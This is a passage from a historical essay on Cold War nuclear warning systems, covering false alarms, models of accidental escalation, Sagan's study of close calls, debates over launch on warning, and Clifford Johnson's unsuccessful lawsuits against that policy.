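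An alert also removes some of the checks that normally keep forces under control. "That, after all, is what it means to go on alert," Bracken wrote. His historical model was the summer of 1914, when European armies mobilized in response to one another and political leaders lost control of the process. He pointed out that the mobilization plans had worked as intended and nothing had malfunctioned.

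### Two stable systems can make an unstable one

Boris Raushenbakh, a Soviet specialist in control theory, made the argument more precise in *Computer War*. He imagined two sides whose computers and software work perfectly. Each side responds in proportion to the danger signs it detects. One sign leads it to watch more closely, two lead it to begin preparations, and only six lead to nuclear war. If the signs disappear, it steps back down. Either side would be stable on its own, but one side's preparations are danger signs to the other.

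A simplified calculation shows when this coupling becomes dangerous. Suppose a false alarm raises side A's readiness by one unit. Side B then raises its readiness by b units for every unit A adds, and A responds by a units for every unit B adds. Each increase in A's readiness is ab times the previous one, so the total increase is 1 + ab + (ab)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − ab) if ab is less than 1. If each side responds with half a unit for every unit the other adds, ab is 0.25 and A's readiness levels off 1.33 units above where it started. If each responds with 1.2 units, ab is 1.44 and readiness keeps growing until somebody intervenes.

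If coupling tightens during an alert, as Bracken claims, then a and b grow as readiness grows. A small disturbance that would die out in peacetime could then grow in a crisis. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, B's reaction to A's precautions also seems to confirm the false alarm that led A to take them.

Nobody could measure a and b in advance. Each side kept its procedures secret, so the other had to program its computers with guesses about them. Raushenbakh pointed out that the two systems would operate together for the first time on real duty. Computer scientists had made a similar complaint about specifications, but here even a perfect specification of one side's system would leave out the other side's half of the combined system.

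Raushenbakh considered whether each side could break the loop by ignoring minor signs and responding only to an unmistakable attack. Programmers would then have to decide, probably years ahead, what to do if the sensors detected only three or four of the five signs expected from a real attack. The other signs might be missing because of deception, or because there was no attack. His example assumes that computers make these decisions, so it fits the space weapons he was criticizing better than the warning system of 1980, in which people made them.

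### Four reports in one night

A chain of alerts can also begin with several unrelated events that seem connected. Bracken's example is from 5 November 1956, when Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal and Soviet forces were suppressing the uprising in Hungary. Moscow had sent London and Paris a strong warning and had proposed to Washington that American and Soviet forces act together in Suez. That night, the American military command in Europe learned that unidentified jets were flying over Turkey, and three more alarming reports arrived.

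| Report | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Jets over Turkey | Radar had detected a flock of swans |
| 100 Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria | A much smaller escort was bringing Syria's president home from Moscow |
| A British bomber shot down over Syria | The bomber had a mechanical failure |
| A Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles | The fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise |

The reports supported one another. Only a Soviet MiG could have shot down a bomber flying so high, so its loss made the report of MiGs more believable. The fleet's movement fitted too, because the Soviet navy would have wanted its ships out of the Black Sea before a war. General Andrew Goodpaster, a White House aide, reportedly feared that the events "might trigger off all the NATO operations plan", which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

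Bracken admitted that the White House's reaction is not fully known, and the only forces he described as going on alert that night were Turkish. The case is therefore weak evidence that war was close, but better evidence that a second source does not always correct the first. In June 1980 officers could compare a false display with sensors that showed nothing. In 1956 the separate sources were all consistent with one another, and two of the reports were based on a real lost bomber and a real moving fleet.

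Bracken expected such coincidences to become more common as sensors covered more of the world. If a network produces an average of 0.2 alarming false reports a night, independently of one another, four or more will arrive on the same night about once in 48 years. If wider coverage doubles the average to 0.4, this will happen about once every three and a half years. A network can therefore become better at detecting attacks and also produce many more false patterns.

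### How much American forces depended on warning

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading researcher on nuclear command, explained why commanders might feel unable to wait for confusing warning data to become clear. *Don't Count on NORAD's Computers* (Horwood, 1985), a review of Blair's book *Strategic Command and Control* and one by Daniel Ford, reported that an enemy could probably disable the American command system by destroying as few as 50 targets, including headquarters, satellite control centers and telephone exchanges. The missiles might survive such an attack with nobody able to order their launch.

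This weakened the argument that American forces could safely absorb an attack and respond later. Blair (2014) cited General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War. According to Butler, official policy assumed the country could accept a first wave of attacks, but operational practice had developed differently. Butler thought a president in a crisis would have needed far more determination to withhold an attack than to authorize one.

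The war plans added to this pressure. According to the National Security Archive (2019), planners had long listed Soviet command centers, missile sites and air bases as "time urgent" targets that American forces had to destroy quickly. If the missiles were launched late, many of these targets would be empty when they hit. Blair wrote a study of command problems and launch on warning for the Office of Technology Assessment, but the Pentagon classified it so highly that the Archive could not find it. Outsiders must therefore rely partly on the judgment of Blair and Butler, who both knew the system from the inside.

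Ford quoted the analyst John Steinbruner, who compared the forces to a gun with many safety catches. The catches were on in normal times, and the United States had never taken them all off. Steinbruner doubted that anybody could control the volatile situation that would result if it did.

### Bereanu's model of self-activation

In *Self-Activation of the World Nuclear Weapons System* (1983), Bernard Bereanu, a mathematician in Bucharest, tried to express the danger as a formula. He argued that the arms race was turning two opposing arsenals into one stockpile that could activate itself at random. The trigger would be an error in warning software. Faster missiles, or missiles closer to their targets, would sharply increase the probability of activation, which under certain conditions would eventually reach 1.

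Marsh described Bereanu's model as four linked parts: an American warning system, an American launch system, and their Soviet counterparts. In the model, a false alarm triggers an American launch, Soviet sensors detect it, and the Soviet Union launches too. Marsh objected that the links were not automatic, because people judged the warnings and because the launch computers were separate from the warning system. This is a serious objection. Bereanu expected computers to take over more of the decisions, but if they did not, officers could still stop a false alarm from causing a launch, as they had during the false alerts.

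The probability of accidental war approaches 1 over time unless the yearly risk shrinks fast enough. If the chance of war is p every year, the chance of avoiding it for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 percent, this falls to one half after 69 years and keeps falling toward zero. But if engineers and diplomats halve the risk every year, starting from 1 percent, the total chance of war never exceeds about 2 percent. Horwood wrote that nuclear war was certain unless countries dismantled the weapons, and called this "scientific fact, not open to debate", but the conclusion depends on how the yearly risk changes.

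### How often false alarms overlap

In *Overlapping False Alarms*, Linn Sennott, a mathematician at Illinois State University, studied the narrower problem of how often a second false alarm begins before officers have resolved the first. Sennott thought two such alarms might seem to corroborate each other. The paper applies queueing theory, which companies use to predict how long customers will wait. It treats false alarms as customers and the command system as a single clerk who serves them one at a time.

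The result can be approximated from the 78 conferences on possible threats that NORAD held in 1979. If each detection took five minutes to resolve and detections arrived at random, officers would have been busy with one for 78 × 5 = 390 of the year's 525,600 minutes. Any new detection would then have had a chance of 390/525,600, or about 0.0007, of arriving while officers were still resolving another. With 78 detections a year, the expected number of overlaps is 78² × 5/525,600, or about 0.06 a year, which is one about every 17 years.

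Sennott used an average of 144 conferences a year for 1977 to 1984 and a resolution time of 3.5 minutes, halfway between a reported minimum of one minute and a known case of six. This gave one overlap about every seven years. The calculation squares the number of detections, so doubling that number makes overlaps four times as frequent. At the 1983 rate of 255 conferences, the same calculation gives one overlap every 1.6 years.

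These figures estimate how often officers would have two unresolved detections at once, and it would take much more than such an overlap to start a war. With NORAD's yearly counts and five minutes for each detection, the formula predicts one or two overlaps between 1977 and 1983. If they happened, officers dealt with them. Marsh also suggested that a second alarm could have the opposite effect from the one Sennott feared, because officers who had already decided that the first was false might take the second as further evidence that something had broken.

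Sennott applied the same method to dual phenomenology, the rule that satellites and radars must both report an attack. The rule fails if a false radar alarm begins while a false satellite alarm is still unresolved. With 100 false alarms a year from each kind of sensor, this would happen about once in 15 years. Marsh estimated that two false alarms would coincide less than once in 19,000 years.

Marsh and Sennott used nearly the same mathematics. Marsh assumed one false alarm a year and allowed 27 minutes for a second to arrive. For the 15-year estimate, Sennott assumed 100 a year from each kind of sensor and allowed 3.5 minutes. Marsh counted only events serious enough for a threat assessment conference, while Sennott counted every conference called to evaluate a possible threat. Sennott had no separate figures for satellites and radars, so the estimate only shows what would follow from the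 assumed rate, which may be far too high. Marsh's definition is the better guide to how often officers in peacetime came close to believing an attack was real. Sennott's would matter more if a crisis led them to take ordinary detections seriously.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) examined such a crisis in *Accidental Nuclear War*. They found that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning, and cited evidence that both superpowers expected to adopt this policy. They concluded that, under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

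A rough calculation shows how such a result can arise. At 144 alarms a year, a 30-day crisis would bring about 12. Suppose the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with an average of 3.5 minutes. The chance that an alarm lasts more than ten minutes is then e^(−10/3.5), or about 6 percent. If leaders had only ten minutes, there would be about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the 12 alarms would still be unresolved when their time ran out.

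But the same assumptions imply about eight alarms lasting more than ten minutes in each year of peacetime, while NORAD never held more than two threat assessment conferences in any year from 1977 to 1983. An unresolved alarm also does not force a president to fire. A risk of one half therefore depends on officers and leaders behaving very differently in a crisis, and the peacetime figures cannot show whether they would.

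### When alarms are not independent

All these calculations assume that alarms occur independently. Sennott recognized that the estimates would be too low if alarms tended to cluster. The false alarms of May and June 1980 clustered after a single chip failed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault defeats safeguards that were supposed to be separate.

Even a rare common cause can produce more overlapping detections than chance does. If only one in a hundred of the 78 detections in 1979 had a cause that produced a second detection within minutes, there would be about 0.78 extra overlaps a year. That is roughly 13 times as many as independent detections would produce.

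A crisis is another kind of common cause because it changes how officers interpret everything they see. An appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account that, when assessing a possible attack, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (information about the enemy's intentions and preparations). Any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a severe crisis, intelligence might already point to war, and a single false alarm from one kind of sensor would then be enough.

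On Marsh's figures, one serious false alarm a year means about an 8 percent chance of at least one during a 30-day crisis. By Marsh's method, the chance that two coincide in that period is about one in 240,000. If tension takes the place of the second sensor, the risk of a mistaken high-confidence assessment is therefore almost 20,000 times greater.

Blair also reported that NORAD worried about saboteurs and jamming, and that during a nuclear crisis it would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a positive sign of attack. An ordinary breakdown, which in peacetime would have been treated only as missing data, could then have counted as evidence of war.

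People are subject to the same effect. Marianne Frankenhaeuser, a Swedish psychologist whose *To Err is Human* appeared in the same collection as Sennott's paper, wrote that stress narrows attention and that people tend to distort messages toward what they expect. Someone who has spent hours watching a quiet screen may also be briefly unable to think when an alarm sounds. Officers who all expect an attack are not independent checks on one another, even in different command posts.

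To calculate the probability of war, Barrett and colleagues also needed to know how often a leader would launch after receiving false but convincing signs of attack during a crisis. They found no historical case to base an estimate on, so their model allowed any probability from 0 to 1.

### The missing Soviet reaction

The predicted chain reaction did not happen in June 1980. According to Borning, Pentagon officials said they had seen no discernible rise in Soviet readiness after the American alert. If two tightly coupled forces amplified each other's movements, Soviet forces would probably have responded when 100 American bomber crews started their engines.

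Officials would not draw a general conclusion from this. When reporters asked Assistant Secretary of Defense Thomas Ross about the danger of escalating responses, he said, "I'm going to duck that question." At a later press conference, neither Assistant Secretary Gerald Dinneen nor other officials could promise that another false alert would not start a chain reaction.

The lack of a reaction is good evidence that the coupling was weak during a short alert on a quiet night. Bracken had already said it was weak in peacetime, so calm nights are not evidence for or against his theory, which makes it hard to test. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a better test. According to Barrett and colleagues, American forces spent 30 days at raised alert levels, and Soviet forces were on alert for almost the same period. The alerts did not run out of control as the mobilizations of 1914 had, and the two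 governments reached an agreement while their forces were still on alert.

That is a real difficulty for the comparison with 1914, but it is only one case, and the warning systems of 1962 covered much less and reacted more slowly than those of the 1980s. By then the Soviet half of the combined system was very large. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, notes that at its peak the Soviet Union kept thousands of warheads on alert, ready for use at short notice.

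### Sagan's test of the two theories

Another objection came from high reliability theory, developed by researchers who studied organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews. They found that such organizations put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. If they were right, a well-run military command could handle even a complex, tightly coupled system, and the repairs after 1980 were the kind of learning they would expect.

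Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared this optimistic theory with Perrow's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Both theories were compatible with the absence of an accidental nuclear war, so he looked for close calls and asked whether the safeguards had worked as their designers intended. American nuclear forces were a hard test for Perrow's theory. They had plenty of money, strict discipline and a very strong reason to avoid an accident, so the optimistic theory should have done well.

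Sagan's research in formerly classified archives revealed dangerous mistakes that the public had not known about. During the Cuban crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. This set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their aircraft believing that war might have begun. An official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Two days later, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it.

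On 28 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators detected a satellite near Cuba just as someone inserted a test tape that simulated a missile attack. They reported a missile heading for Florida and discovered the mistake only after nothing exploded. Sennott later tried to calculate how likely two false indications were to overlap in this way. In 1979 test data entered NORAD's live warning display, which counts against the claim that organizations reliably learn.

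Sagan also examined a case in which a backup created a new danger. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the warning radar at Thule, Greenland. SAC kept a bomber in the area so that its crew could report whether the base was still there if communications failed. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but did not cause a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, and commanders would have lost both sources of information just when the evidence suggested a Soviet attack.

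Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. In his view, good sense by people on the scene, restraint by people outside the organization and luck prevented disaster more often than the planned safeguards did. The Soviet pilots who did not fire on the U-2, for example, were not part of any American safety procedure.

Defenders of the official view can reply that trained people using good sense were the safeguard they had described. SAC's B-52s also provided meaningful evidence of reliability, flying about 20 million miles on airborne alert around the time of the Cuban crisis without a reported accident. But a false alarm that ends safely may show either that the system catches errors or that the country has avoided disaster only by luck so far. Sagan himself called this difficulty "the catch 22 of close calls", as the Hudson Institute notes.

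The details of each case can partly resolve this disagreement. In November 1979 officers used direct sensor data to reject the false warning, as the designers had planned. That alert supports the optimists, but the October 1962 one does not, because the operators had to wait for an explosion that never came.

Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, argued that leaders who understood what nuclear war would do to their countries would fear it and take great care to avoid it. Sagan answered that organizations produce accidents regardless of what their leaders want. Waltz's argument is most convincing about deliberate attacks, and less reassuring about a leader who wants to avoid war but believes that the other side has already started one.

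Safety engineers later criticized both theories. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) credits Perrow with identifying two features that increase risk, but rejects his conclusion as unnecessarily pessimistic and proposes a systems approach to safety instead. The 1980 repairs support this criticism, since the new line-test messages removed one harmful interaction and SAC's sensor check loosened the coupling. But neither repair could change how the Soviet Union would react to an American alert, a part of the system that American engineers did not control.

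Blair wanted to loosen the coupling further by building a command system that could survive an attack, so that a president would not have to answer a warning within minutes. He called this proposal "no immediate second use". In *On the Brink*, a review of a later book on nuclear accidents, Sagan likewise argued that no reasonable goal for the American arsenal required keeping more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger.

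## Launch on warning and the Johnson v. Weinberger lawsuit

Blair wanted to spare presidents from having to respond to a warning within minutes. Launch on warning requires them to do so, using evidence from sensors and computers. Officials argued about this policy in public and in secret, and in 1984 a computer professional asked a federal court to declare it unconstitutional.

### Why accuracy put the silos at risk

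Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. Borning put this at 1,300 meters for the old American Titan II and 280 meters for the Minuteman III. Soviet missiles had improved about as much, from 1,400 meters to 350.

Reducing a warhead's circular error from 1,400 to 350 meters greatly increases its chance of destroying a missile silo. If the circular error is c, the chance of landing within a distance r of the target is 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²). Suppose a warhead has to land within 300 meters to destroy a silo. Its chance of doing so is about 3 percent with a circular error of 1,400 meters and 40 percent with an error of 350 meters. With the smaller error, two warheads together have a 64 percent chance, so an attacker could use one missile with ten warheads against five silos and expect to destroy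 about three of them. The 300 meters is an assumption, but with any similar figure it is clear why planners began to worry about a first strike.

More accurate missiles did not threaten submarines at sea or aircraft. But American doctrine required land-based missiles, submarines and bombers each to be able to retaliate, so the vulnerability of land-based missiles still mattered. The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its weapons on land, so more of its arsenal was at risk. It also faced American Pershing II missiles in Europe, which had a reported circular error of 30 meters and could arrive within 12 minutes. Soviet officials threatened to adopt launch on warning in response, although the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, denied in March 1983 that they were doing so.

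If the United States launched its missiles early, the attacking warheads would hit empty silos, but the president would have to decide quickly. According to a 1975 study published by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch. The BMEWS radars would detect the attacking missiles about halfway through their 30-minute flight, so waiting for radar detection would leave about eight minutes to assess the attack, reach the president and decide. Acting on satellite data alone might give the president 20 minutes, but without the radar data that was supposed to help catch false alarms.

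### What officials said in public

Officials preferred to leave the Soviet Union unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. General Ellis of SAC testified that launch on warning was "an option" the United States had to keep, because an enemy could not be certain it would not be used. An attacker would have to plan for the possibility that the silos would be empty. General Herres, NORAD's commander, later gave similar testimony.

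The issue became more prominent in 1983, when the Reagan administration needed somewhere to base the MX, a new land-based missile. After a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, reported in April, the administration gave up looking for a less vulnerable basing method. It proposed putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos, which Soviet missiles already threatened.

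In May, senators asked Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, how this made sense. The two men repeatedly answered that the missiles would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack". Vessey added that "the Soviets have no assurance that we will ride out the attack". When senators asked whether the United States was moving toward a policy of launching under attack, both refused to say.

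Their defense of the MX relied on launch on warning, but they did not admit that it was a policy. If the United States were certain to wait to launch, the new missiles would be as vulnerable as the old ones. Blair was blunter in his testimony, saying that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning" because commanders doubted that they could absorb an attack and still retaliate. He thought the warning system tolerated faults fairly well, but not well enough to justify depending on it.

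Some writers used "launch under attack" for a launch that required stronger confirmation than a first warning, while others used it interchangeably with "launch on warning." During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs defined both terms as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead.

### Garwin's fifty missiles

The physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime defense consultant, made the most detailed case for a system that could launch under attack. He proposed activating it only if American submarines became vulnerable, since until then they could retaliate without haste. If several infrared satellites detected a massive attack, the United States would launch about 50 Minuteman III missiles with their warheads unarmed, then arm them in flight by encrypted command. The country's leaders would only have to judge whether a massive attack was really under way, because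 planners would have settled everything else beforehand.

Garwin argued that this would be no more prone to accidental or unauthorized launches than the existing system. Each missile would respond only to a secret 20-digit code. He calculated that even if lightning or electrical noise produced 1,000 random signals every minute, and a single code were enough to fire the missiles, the risk of a signal matching the code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

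The arithmetic is correct. A random signal has one chance in 10²⁰ of matching a 20-digit code. A thousand signals a minute is about 526 million a year, so the average wait for a match would be about 190 billion years.

Borning accepted the calculation "in a narrow sense" but called it "most misleading", because it covered only one possible failure, a random code matching the real one. A false warning could also cause a launch, because people who believed it would send the real code. Even if convincing false warnings came only once in a million years, they would be 190,000 times as common as random matches. Garwin's plan would also have abandoned dual phenomenology, because it did not wait for radar confirmation. Having several satellites protects against the failure of one, but they can all misread the same source of heat.

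Garwin had taken some account of false warnings. He wanted the missiles to fly unarmed partly because, if someone launched them by mistake, he would "prefer not to have armed the missiles". In 1979 and 1980 officers recognized the false data within about six minutes, and a missile flies for about half an hour, so they might well have found a similar error before anyone sent the arming code. Launching only 50 missiles would also have left most of the force in its silos after a mistake.

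But Soviet officers would have seen 50 missiles coming and had no way to tell that the warheads were unarmed. Borning thought they might retaliate before the missiles landed. The safeguard therefore protected the Soviet Union from an American mistake only if Soviet commanders were willing to wait, which American planners were reluctant to do themselves.

In a real attack, the arming command would have to reach the missiles while enemy warheads were landing on American headquarters and communications centers. Garwin also considered launching the missiles armed and sending a command to disarm them if the warning proved false. Retaliation would then not depend on damaged communications, but a lost disarm command would turn a false alarm into a nuclear attack.

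### Odom's objection inside the White House

The government had already put a larger version of the idea into its war plan. In 1970, years before he became secretary of defense, Harold Brown wrote that the possibility of launch on warning would make an attack on the Minuteman fields "relatively risky and unattractive". In office, he supported an option to launch under attack. He first planned to launch only land-based missiles, but SAC persuaded him that the plan's objectives also required bombers and submarine missiles. The option the military adopted was therefore much less restrained than Garwin's proposal for 50 unarmed missiles.

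In the fall of 1979, when both the Mount Hebo report and the NORAD test-data alert occurred, William Odom advised the White House to cancel the launch-on-warning option. According to the National Security Archive, he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missile fields were under attack. Odom received the late-night reports of false alerts himself, and he did not base his objection on general theories of software.

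He also had two military objections. The American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos", because the missiles in them would already have been launched. Their explosions and radiation could also destroy American warheads arriving in a later wave, an effect that planners called fratricide. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because the war plan's urgent targets included command centers and air bases as well as silos. It also does not answer Brown, whose main aim was to make a Soviet planner doubt that an attack would work. Such a deterrent can succeed even if using it would be foolish. But the plan must be ready to use, so a false warning could lead someone to use it.

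Others in the Carter administration thought a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Such doubts went back at least to the Kennedy administration. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, told a senator in 1961 that a 15-minute warning was long enough to confer, decide and launch many of the missiles. But a witness recalled that McNamara was "furious" when a general later used launch on warning to justify a new satellite. He said the United States would never launch on warning under Kennedy, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived.

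The government disregarded Odom's advice. Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13, a secret order on nuclear planning, was meant to keep the deterrent value of launch on warning without depending on it. Under the directive, American policy was not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but Soviet planners had to be left with "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond". The United States therefore had the option to launch on warning but had not committed itself to using it, which largely settles the public dispute over whether the policy existed.

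### Johnson's complaint

Clifford Johnson was a computer professional from London. According to an item in the newsletter that Neumann edited, he acted because American cruise missiles had arrived in his home town. On 29 February 1984, with advice and an endorsement from CPSR but no lawyer, he filed a complaint against Weinberger in federal court in San Francisco.

Johnson defined a launch-on-warning capability as any set of procedures that allowed the United States to fire retaliatory nuclear missiles in response to an electronic warning of attacking missiles, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. The definition covered only missiles that could not be recalled, so it excluded bombers. He asked the court to declare such a capability unconstitutional in peacetime, but did not ask it to order anything dismantled.

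Johnson argued that launch on warning required a response so quick that neither the president nor anyone acting for the president could exercise competent judgment. He concluded that the procedures were "essentially autonomous" and that a computer error had a substantial probability of starting a nuclear war. He based two constitutional claims on this argument. First, the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but a computer error could start one before Congress had met. Second, the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, but a president who has no time to judge has in effect handed that command to a machine. In a second count, Johnson claimed that the procedures breached the United Nations Charter, which binds the United States to settle peacetime disputes without endangering peace.

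Johnson's argument was weakest where it moved from saying the decision would be rushed to saying that computers would make it. Science for the People's *Launch On Warning*, an article by critics of the Pentagon, also warned that the decision would be left entirely to machines. But Brown and the two senators had insisted that only people could order a response, and even Garwin, who wanted planners to settle almost everything in advance, left it to the country's leaders to judge whether an attack was real. Johnson had a better case that approving a launch within a few minutes, on the basis of a computer's report, is a poor kind of judgment. But a court would have found it hard to turn that into a rule about how many minutes the Constitution requires.

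Johnson attached the Hart–Goldwater report to the complaint as evidence of error. His lawyer in the appeal, Claudia Brisson, told the judges that the report described "thousands of false alerts" a year, and she quoted its count of routine missile display conferences. According to the senators, computer errors had caused none of those conferences, so the count was poor evidence for Johnson's case. She then quoted a more relevant passage, which acknowledged that a computer or communications equipment might send out false information. The chip failure of June 1980 would have been stronger evidence than the count, because that error reached SAC and caused its crews to move.

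### The political question doctrine

The district court dismissed the suit on 18 July 1984, before Weinberger had answered the complaint. It relied on the political question doctrine, under which federal courts decline to decide certain matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. In *Koohi v. U.S.*, a case about the shooting down of a civilian Airbus, judges explained that the doctrine keeps courts from intruding on "certain policy choices and value judgments".

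The main precedent was *Baker v. Carr*, a 1962 Supreme Court decision that listed several signs of a political question. The two that mattered here were that the text of the Constitution commits the issue to another branch of government and that judges have no workable legal standard for resolving it. For example, a court might have no legal test for how reliable a warning system must be, even if it could determine whether Congress had declared war.

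Another group had just lost a similar case in New York. In *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (1984), people living near the British base at Greenham Common and members of Congress argued that putting cruise missiles there created a substantial risk of nuclear war. The members of Congress also argued that the deployment violated their power to declare war. The judge dismissed the suit because courts had no manageable standards for deciding it. The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit (1985), did not question that analysis.

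### The argument of 10 July 1985

Three judges, Ferguson, Norris and Wiggins, heard Johnson's appeal in San Francisco at the Ninth Circuit (1985), the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The surviving transcript has gaps and misheard words, some corrected in parentheses. When Brisson began to quote the Hart–Goldwater report, a judge interrupted and asked her to talk about *Baker v. Carr* instead, and the computers' record hardly came up again.

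When the judges asked what Johnson was seeking, Brisson said that he wanted a declaration and that a later suit might seek an order if members of the armed forces were willing to testify. A judge asked whether launch on warning was in operation or still under development. Brisson first said that the complaint alleged it existed, then that it was "openly threatened and certainly possible", then agreed that it had not been implemented, and finally said that the complaint might need an amendment. The declassified papers show that an option to launch under attack had been in the war plan for about six years, but Johnson had no access to those papers and had to argue from public statements.

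A judge also asked whether Congress could fix the problem by approving the policy. Brisson answered that approval would resolve Johnson's claim about declaring war, but not his claim that the president had delegated command to a computer. Under the delegation claim, no law could make peacetime launch on warning constitutional. She also said that Johnson's objection would no longer apply once a war had started, and that it did not cover weapons that intercept missiles, including those of SDI.

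John Penrose, the government's lawyer, did not defend the policy itself. He said the issue was whether launch on warning belonged in court, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He relied on *Baker v. Carr* and argued that the Constitution had plainly given military and diplomatic affairs to Congress and the president.

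The judges pressed Penrose at least as hard. One said the case raised a constitutional issue because only Congress can declare war. Penrose replied that presidents may commit forces to limited conflicts. A judge asked whether firing nuclear missiles would be limited, and Penrose said it would be limited in time. "It would be very limited in time for everyone," the judge answered. Penrose also argued that Congress had approved any launch-on-warning capability by paying for it. A judge replied that funding something is not the same as approving it.

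One judge then stated Johnson's theory more clearly than Johnson's lawyer had. The judge said that if a computer would decide to strike without human involvement, then deciding to install the system was itself a decision to go to war, and the president had made it without Congress. Penrose said he was not sure that this was Johnson's theory. He later conceded that, on the right facts, courts could decide whether a president had taken the country to war unlawfully. This weakened any claim that courts could never rule on war powers, and left him to argue that Johnson's case did not present such facts.

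A judge asked Penrose whether, if foreign bombers had approached American soil around the time of Pearl Harbor, the president would have had to convene Congress before sending up fighters or attacking the airfield the bombers came from. Penrose said no, and argued that Johnson's theory would stop the government from preparing for a missile that could reach Washington from a submarine in three minutes. The comparison is fair to the extent that a president need not wait for a declaration of war to repel an attack. But people could see the bombers, whereas Johnson's complaint was about computers that might report an attack that wasn't happening.

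The same judge accepted "at face value" that mistakes could happen and that the United States might respond to an attack that was not taking place. This was "the fear of everybody". Toward the end, a judge observed that all machines, including automobiles, are fallible, much like the objection about airliners. Penrose ran out of time just as he was turning to the lack of a manageable legal standard, probably his best argument.

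The Ninth Circuit did not mention this appeal in its later opinions in Johnson's cases, so they do not show how it ended. Johnson was pursuing a second suit when Borning's article appeared in February 1987, so he evidently did not get his declaration.

### Why the second suit failed

The new complaint addressed one of the weaknesses the judges had found. Johnson now alleged, in Borning's summary, that the secretary of defense was already operating a launch-on-warning capability. He also changed his claim about delegation, arguing that a president would have no time to decide, so the power to launch would pass unlawfully to subordinates. This was more plausible than a launch by computer alone. Finally, he added a Fifth Amendment claim that the policy threatened his life and property without due process.

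The district court dismissed this suit too as a political question, on 29 April 1987. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), but for a different reason. Judge Beezer wrote for the panel that Johnson lacked standing, the right to bring the case. A plaintiff has to show an actual injury that can fairly be traced to the defendant and that a ruling would probably remedy. Beezer called any conclusions about the effects of nuclear strategy "at best, speculative". He also considered the danger "pervasively shared", which made it a matter for elected officials. He found Johnson's knowledge of computers "irrelevant", since expertise does not give a person a stake of his own. Because Johnson lacked standing, the panel did not consider whether the case raised a political question.

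Earlier the same year, in *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988), the Ninth Circuit had allowed a suit over radio towers built to keep working through nuclear explosions. The plaintiffs had standing because they alleged specific harm to people who lived near the towers or used the land, whereas a danger shared by the whole country gave no one the right to sue. The plaintiffs were also challenging how the Air Force had studied the environmental effects, so the court did not have to judge defense policy. They still lost on the main point, because the court held that the Air Force did not have to assess the effects of a nuclear war.

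The ruling reversed the burden of proof that the computer scientists had proposed. Borning argued that if nobody could establish how likely a disastrous error was, the government should not depend on the system. In court, the same uncertainty counted against Johnson, because he had to show an injury that was more than speculative. Both positions are reasonable, because a court needs a concrete injury before it can act, while a government choosing a strategy has to consider dangers it cannot measure. The word "speculative" referred to Johnson's right to sue and was not a finding that accidental war was unlikely.

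Johnson did not ask for a rehearing or for review by the Supreme Court. On 1 May 1989 he filed a third suit, this time against General John Chain, SAC's commander, and the officers in the chain of command for launching Minuteman and MX missiles. Unusually, he asked the district court to find that he had standing and then to dismiss the case again as a political question. Presumably he hoped the appeals court would then rule on that issue.

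In *Johnson v. Chain* (1992), three Ninth Circuit judges ruled that Johnson could not relitigate the matter by naming different defendants. They wrote that he had already had a full and fair opportunity to argue both standing and the political question. He had argued both, but the 1988 panel had expressly declined to decide the political question. The 1992 decision was also unpublished, which limited its use as a precedent.

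Johnson's litigation therefore established very little about launch on warning. No court ruled on whether the warning computers were reliable, whether the United States would launch on their evidence, or whether the Constitution allowed it to. The government never had to give evidence on these points. For the 1985 hearing, the judges had to assume Johnson's factual claims were true, as courts generally do when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case at the start, so their sympathetic remarks about computer error were not findings.

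### The option since the Cold War

Because the courts would not rule on launch on warning, the policy was left to presidents. As a candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping a large force on high alert might create "unacceptable risks" of accidental or unauthorized launch. Barack Obama called for reducing the role of launch under attack in nuclear planning. According to the National Security Archive, neither changed the posture that allows the Minuteman force to launch quickly, perhaps to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon. Russia appears to have kept a similar option. Remarks by Vladimir Putin in October 2018 strongly suggested that Russian forces were prepared to strike back on warning.

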